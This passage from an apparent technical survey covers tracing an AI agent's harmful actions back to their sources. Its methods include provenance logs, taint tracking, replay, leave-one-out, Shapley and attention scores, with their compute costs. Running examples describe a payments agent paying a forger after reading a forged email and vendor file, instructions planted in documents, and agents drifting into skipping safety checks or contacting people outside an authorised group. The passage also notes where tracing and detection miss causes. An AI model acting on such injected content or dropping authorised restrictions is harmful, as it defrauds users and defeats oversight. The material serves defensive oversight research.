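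Xiao and colleagues tested which route mattered by repairing the memory, the conversation or both, three turns after the error, with one of the models. Repairing the conversation removed 27.5% of the remaining effect, repairing the memory removed 70.2%, and repairing both removed 98.3%. These results probably overstate memory's share somewhat, because the researchers kept only the dialogues in which the assistant had saved the error.

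A retrieved memory can influence an agent through more than its text. *REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes one relationship in the stored records at a time and reruns the agent's decision. In tests with GPT-6 Astra, swapping the scores attached to past actions changed the agent's decisions, but moving whole records to other positions did not. The same test would suit Qian and colleagues' customer-service agent, which issued a refund after retrieving highly scored refunds from memory. If the agent stopped giving refunds once other actions had the high scores, the scores would explain its choice better than the presence of the records.

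A false memory can be hard to trace because the error may have entered when the system extracted, updated, deleted or retrieved a record. *MemTrace* (2026) treats these as separate kinds of error, distinct from a wrong response to correct memories. Comparing the records helps only if they disagree. *MemDoctor* (2026) notes that when every record and every version contains the same wrong value, all checks based on memory pass. Without outside feedback, its model detected no error in two thirds of the planted distortions.

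A changed file can carry influence in the same way. If the payments agent saves the forged account to its payee list, the entry looks like any other in a later session, and that session's transcript doesn't contain the email.

### Which records connect a copy to its source

To trace the payee entry back to the email, the overseer needs the same full log of model requests as for a replay, but from both sessions, along with:

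- an identifier for every outside input, such as the email
- for every summary, memory or file that the agent wrote, its version and the step that wrote it
- for every later read, the version that the agent received

Records of what led to an agent's decisions are called provenance. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) links each decision to the prompts, tools, responses and data behind it, so an investigator can trace a faulty decision back to its source and forward to other results it affected. If the operator kept only an ordinary log, *AgentTrails* (2026) can reconstruct some of these links, but there is no benchmark yet for checking the accuracy of the reconstructed links.

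Links between an action and earlier observations show what could have influenced the action. The model reads its whole context before each response, so if that context contains an email and a calendar output when the agent makes a transfer, a complete record links the transfer to both. Narrowing down the possible influences requires a test of whether the agent passed the content on, and exact text matching fails once the agent paraphrases.

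*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which first looks for a unique marker it attached to the source, then for shared strings of characters, and then for similar meaning, first in the whole document and then in smaller chunks. It also stores source labels with each saved memory, so a later session can recover them. If the source's content doesn't appear in the action, a language model judges whether the agent would have acted the same way without that source.

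On 400 test scenarios, NeuroTaint achieved an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of 0.928. A tracker that relies on source labels and known tool paths scored 0.522. This is strong evidence that NeuroTaint can follow rewritten text, although Cai and colleagues based the labels on how they designed each scenario, not on reruns.

Similar content, such as a shared account number, is still weak evidence of influence because the agent may have got it elsewhere. The last test only predicts what the agent would do. It also checks one source at a time, so if either of two documents would have been enough on its own, the test could wrongly rule out both as influences.

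### When many small observations add up

Each trace so far has led back to one email or memory, but an agent can also shift gradually, with no single observation that would change the action on its own. Macar and colleagues found this pattern in a model's reasoning about multiple-choice questions. They gave the model a hint favouring a wrong answer and selected reasoning that never mentioned the hint. They then copied increasingly long opening sections of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish.

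The chance of the wrong answer usually rose gradually as they moved more sentences, without a jump at any one of them. The hint's influence had spread through many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. (The model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint.)

Now suppose an agent reads ten messages that each make it slightly more inclined to skip a safety check. Its log-odds of skipping the check start at −5, a 0.7% chance, and each message adds 0.8 to them. After all ten messages, the chance is 95.3%.

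| Change to the ten messages | Chance of skipping the check |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Remove any one | 90% |
| Remove any four | 45% |
| Remove all ten | 0.7% |

Leave-one-out gives each message a score of 0.06, so an overseer looking for a single cause would probably dismiss them all. Measuring how much each message raised the probability as it arrived is also misleading, because the seventh message gets the most credit, 20 percentage points, and the first gets less than 1, although all ten have the same effect on the log-odds. A Shapley value calculated from the probabilities would give each message 9.5 points.

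ContextCite's straight-line formula handled the two forged documents badly, but it fits this example because the messages' effects add up. However, its fitting method pushes small weights towards zero, so it could miss many weak influences. If the messages worked by changing the agent's replies along the way, the overseer would have to replace them as a group and rerun the agent from before the first one. Repeating this with two, five and eight messages replaced would show whether the effect grows with the number of messages.

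Real runs give some evidence of such drift. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares successful and failed runs by how closely their tool calls follow the usual successful path. The gap between the two groups widened steadily through the run, which fits an accumulation of small deviations better than one early mistake. But this comparison uses finished runs, so it doesn't show that removing the deviations would have prevented the failures.

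An agent may also drift while preparing for its final action. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent selecting people to contact came under repeated pressure to widen its search. In all 15 runs it made at least one query that dropped an authorised restriction, but it contacted people outside the permitted group in only two. Doubling the pressure from three messages to six raised the number of runs with such contacts to four of 15, while leaving the purpose of the task vague raised it to 13. The vague instructions therefore had a larger effect than the extra messages, and an overseer who blamed the build-up of messages would have missed it.

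Even deciding where gradual influence begins takes some judgement. In the constructed runs of *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), agreement on the exact step where an agent began to drift was 63.2%, or 84.2% if answers one step apart also counted. An overseer can describe gradual influence more accurately by naming a stretch of the run, rather than a single step, and reporting what happens when the whole stretch is changed.

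## What does each method cost, and what access does it need?

The compute needed to trace an action depends mainly on how much text a model has to process and whether the agent has to run again. As an example, we consider a run of 100 components of 2,000 tokens each, followed by a target action of 100 tokens, where each component is one agent step and its tool output. We assume that every token takes the same compute to process and that a replayed run ends where the recorded one did.

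### Counting tokens

A transformer's results for a token depend only on the tokens before it, so an overseer can store them and reuse them for as long as the text before that token stays the same. This suits the incremental score, which only ever adds text. The model reads the history once and scores the action after each component:

100 × 2,000 + 100 × 100 = 210,000 tokens

Leave-one-out gains less, because deleting a component invalidates the stored results for everything after it. Deleting component i means reprocessing the 100 − i later components and the action. With the first full pass, the total is

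200,100 + Σ over i of [(100 − i) × 2,000 + 100] ≈ 10.1 million tokens

Without stored results, it would be about 20 million.

Sampling Shapley values takes longer still. Each random order takes about 10.1 million tokens, because the model scores the action with one component, then two, and so on up to 100. Reusing stored results would cut this to 210,000 tokens if the components appeared in the shuffled order, but some tool outputs would then come before the calls that produced them.

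| Method | Settings | Work for this run | Needed besides the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading by a model | One pass | 0.2 million tokens, plus the written answer | Any capable model |
| Average attention | One pass | 0.2 million tokens | Weights |
| Incremental score | Stored results | 0.21 million tokens | Token probabilities |
| Gradient | A backward pass costs two forward passes | Equivalent to 0.6 million tokens | Weights |
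| AttnTrace | 30 samples of 40 components | 2.4 million tokens | Weights |
| ContextCite | 32 to 64 random deletions | 3.2 to 6.4 million tokens | Token probabilities |
| Leave-one-out | Stored results | 10.1 million tokens | Token probabilities |
| Shapley | Five random orders | 51 million tokens | Token probabilities |
| Replay from every step | 16 continuations each | 80,800 agent steps, plus the tools | The same model and a working environment |

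Generating the answer can be a large part of the cost of a reading, because a model generates tokens one at a time. In *ReplayRCA*, the 13 models averaged between about 1,100 and 41,700 tokens of hidden reasoning per diagnosis, for transcripts averaging 14,347 tokens.

Counting all tokens equally also understates how much computation methods that use the full history need, because the model compares each token with every earlier one. When the history is this long, these comparisons take about three times as much arithmetic as the rest of the computation in an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token.

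### Rerunning from every step

A replay from step k runs the agent for the remaining 101 − k steps, about 50 on average. With 16 continuations from each step, the total is

16 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) = 80,800 agent steps

The model processes about 160 million tokens if the server stores earlier results, and about 11 billion if it has to reprocess the history at every step. At ten seconds per step, the replays would take nine days one after another, or a little over two hours with 100 copies running at once. Adding placebo replays doubles all these figures.

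Computing Shapley values from replays takes even more model calls. Shah's method holds some steps as recorded and resamples the others, so one random order for this run takes about 80,000 calls, as many as the whole step-by-step test. Reusing results between orders would reduce the number of calls, but Shah rules it out because it would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

### How many continuations are enough?

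Sixteen continuations may be too few or more than necessary, depending on how much the replacement changes the chance of the action. Let p be that chance in the placebo replays, q the chance after the replacement, and m their average. To detect the difference in 80% of experiments, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each group needs about

n = [1.96 √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (p − q)²

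| Chance in placebo replays | Chance after the replacement | Continuations per group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 10 |
| 90% | 50% | 20 |
| 90% | 85% | 690 |
| 10% | 5% | 435 |
| 2% | 0.1% | 450 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |

(The formula is an approximation, so it is sensible to add a few continuations to the smallest groups.)

The first row compares the forged email with a genuine email, and the third compares it with no email. An experiment that uses the wrong comparison can therefore be almost 70 times as expensive, and it also answers a different question.

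Rarer actions take more continuations to test. Detecting a halving of an action's rate p takes roughly 47 / p continuations per group, so an action that occurs once in 1,000 runs needs about 47,000 per group. Even for the careful payments assistant, which pays the forger in 2% of runs, testing five observations would take about 225,000 agent steps at an average of 50 steps per continuation. Most overseers will not be able to run that many for a single incident. Comparing log-probabilities at the step where the run turned, as described earlier, avoids waiting for the action to recur, but it requires access to token probabilities.

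Testing many components also produces false alarms. If none of 100 components matters, tests with a 5% error rate will flag about five. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the overseer can divide the error rate by the number of tests. Detecting a fall from 90% to 50% then takes 48 continuations per group when testing 100 components and 30 when testing five.

### Cheaper versions of the scores

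*AttriBoT* combines several shortcuts for leave-one-out and tests them on questions about documents. Storing earlier results should halve the work, but it made the calculation only 1.6 times as fast. It changed the scores very little. The other shortcuts are approximations.

One way to use fewer tokens is to delete whole groups of text first and then examine only the groups that mattered. In the example run, an overseer could delete ten groups of ten components in turn, keep the two with the highest scores and test their 20 components separately. Without stored results, this takes 2.6 million tokens instead of 20 million. The approximation worked well on ordinary documents, where a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. But if the forged email and the vendor file are in different groups, deleting either group has almost no effect, so the search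 can discard both.

Another shortcut is to compute the scores with a smaller model from the same family. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. Together, the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast, but its ranking matched the passages people had marked as important about 10% less well. The shortcuts can't fix leave-one-out's own errors because they are designed to reproduce its scores.

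For the example run, TracLLM's group search needs about 2.2 million tokens per random order if it returns five components, compared with 10.1 million for ordinary Shapley sampling. Wang and colleagues used this reduction to get better accuracy in about the same time. The table shows their results alongside those of *AttnTrace*, which used the same test. In that test, the documents averaged about 11,000 words, an attacker had planted the same instruction five times, and each method returned five passages.

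| Method | Seconds per output | Share of returned passages that were malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 2.1 | 0.77 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 2.2 | 0.22 |
| AT2 | 2.6 | 0.87 |
| Each passage alone | 4.2 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 8.8 | 0.06 |
| AttnTrace | 21.7 | 0.99 |
| Leave-one-out | 192 | 0.17 |
| TracLLM | 404 | 0.94 |
| ContextCite, 500 deletions | 411 | 0.72 |
| Shapley, five orders | 456 | 0.68 |

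AttnTrace repeatedly picks a random 40% of the passages and averages only the five highest attention weights in each passage. The random selection helps because several copies of an instruction would otherwise split the model's attention, and each would get a low score.

Scoring each passage alone does well for little compute in this test because every planted copy is enough by itself to produce the output. It can do much worse when the output depends on several passages together. In a test with planted pairs of that kind, AttnTrace and TracLLM each found 98% of the malicious passages, but AttnTrace took 21 seconds and TracLLM took 389. All these tests used planted text, so an overseer shouldn't expect 0.99 on ordinary agent runs.

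### Faster restoration

Fast sandboxes save time when returning to an earlier state, but not when continuing from it. In tests on coding tasks, Dong and colleagues restored a state in 1.86 milliseconds with DeltaBox. Two sandboxes based on virtual machines took 0.42 and 0.64 seconds, while copying the files and re-executing the recorded commands took 14.2 seconds. At those speeds, the 1,600 restorations in the example would take about three seconds with DeltaBox, 11 to 17 minutes with the virtual machines, and just over six hours with copying and re-execution.

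If each step takes ten seconds, though, the continuations take 224 hours in total, so even the slowest restoration method adds less than 3% to that time. Fast restoration matters far more for tests that restart the agent and sample only its next action.

DeltaBox also needs a special module in the sandbox's operating system, which an investigator may not be allowed to install on a shared or borrowed machine. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies a running session without administrator rights. The system cut the time to copy a chip-design session from 86.5 to 1.03 seconds.

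### Who has the necessary access?

The usual situation is roughly as follows, although contracts and local arrangements can change it.

| What the method needs | Outside auditor | Company that deploys the agent | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript, with tool outputs | If the company shares it | Yes, if it kept the logs | For its own products, otherwise if the customer shares it |
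| Probabilities for a recorded action | For open-weight models | For open-weight models, and sometimes through the provider | Yes |
| Weights, attention and activations | For open-weight models | For open-weight models | Yes |
| The agent's hidden reasoning | Rarely | Often only a summary | Yes, if it kept the reasoning |
| A working copy of the environment | Rarely | For its own systems | Rarely for a customer's systems |

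With a closed model, usually no one has all the access these methods need. The developer can compute any score, but only the company can restore its mailbox and database, and the company can't look inside the model. An auditor may have only a transcript and can then do little more than read it.

A service that reports token probabilities only for text it has just generated can't be used to score the recorded action after an altered history. Sampling the next action repeatedly is a substitute, but it takes many calls for each component and rarely reproduces an unusual action.

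Missing reasoning can also distort the scores. If the transcript of the payments run omits the agent's reasoning (c7), the forged email will get a higher leave-one-out score, but for a history the agent never acted on. The score rises because the conclusion that the accounts match no longer appears anywhere else.

An auditor without the model's weights can run an open model on the same text. *AttnTrace* used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to trace outputs from GPT-5, a closed model, and found 92% of the malicious passages. Removing the passages it selected cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 60% to zero. This is good evidence that a substitute model can find planted instructions. The substitute could point to the wrong text for subtler influences, which may depend on how the original model was trained.

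### Shortlist first, then replay

A sensible compromise is to select a few candidates using scores that take little compute, then replay only those. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes one such system, ErrorProbe, which traces dependencies back from the visible failure and then executes the candidate steps to check them. *ReplayRCA* tests only one candidate.

Suppose the overseer wants to detect a fall from 90% to 50%. Testing all 100 components, with placebo replays and the correction for false alarms, takes 9,600 continuations, or about 485,000 agent steps. Testing a shortlist of five takes 300 continuations, or about 15,000 steps.

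Each extra candidate then adds 60 continuations, or about 6 million tokens at 2,000 per step. Leave-one-out scores for all 100 components take fewer tokens than testing two more candidates by replay, so it makes little sense to limit the tokens used to build the shortlist. The incremental score, the score for each component alone and a model's reading of the transcript together take about 0.6 million tokens. Taking the top few candidates from each method is better than taking more from one, because the methods make different mistakes. For instance, the incremental score favours early requests, and leave-one-out misses repeated information.

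Replay can't find a cause that isn't on the shortlist, no matter how many times it is run. In *AttriBoT*, the smaller model's top ten passages included 85% of the ones that stood out to the larger model. If a shortlist of agent components did equally well and replay detected 80% of the real causes it tested, the overseer would find 68% of all real causes. Doubling the number of continuations could raise this to at most 85%.

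*AttnTrace* measured a similar loss when a detector for malicious instructions examined only the three highest-scoring passages. When the detector read the whole text, it flagged every document, harmless or not. When it read only the three passages, it flagged just 6% of harmless documents but missed up to 21% of attacks, depending on the attack type.

To check for a missing cause, the overseer can replace all the shortlisted observations at once and rerun the agent from before the first one. If the harmful action still occurs often, something outside the list is probably contributing. In the payments run, replacing the email but not the vendor file would leave the chance of fraud at 30%, which is a good reason to keep looking.

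The list may be incomplete even if the action stops. An agent that pays only when the email and the file agree would stop paying if either one changed, so the test would look like a complete success even though the overseer had never examined the other forged document.
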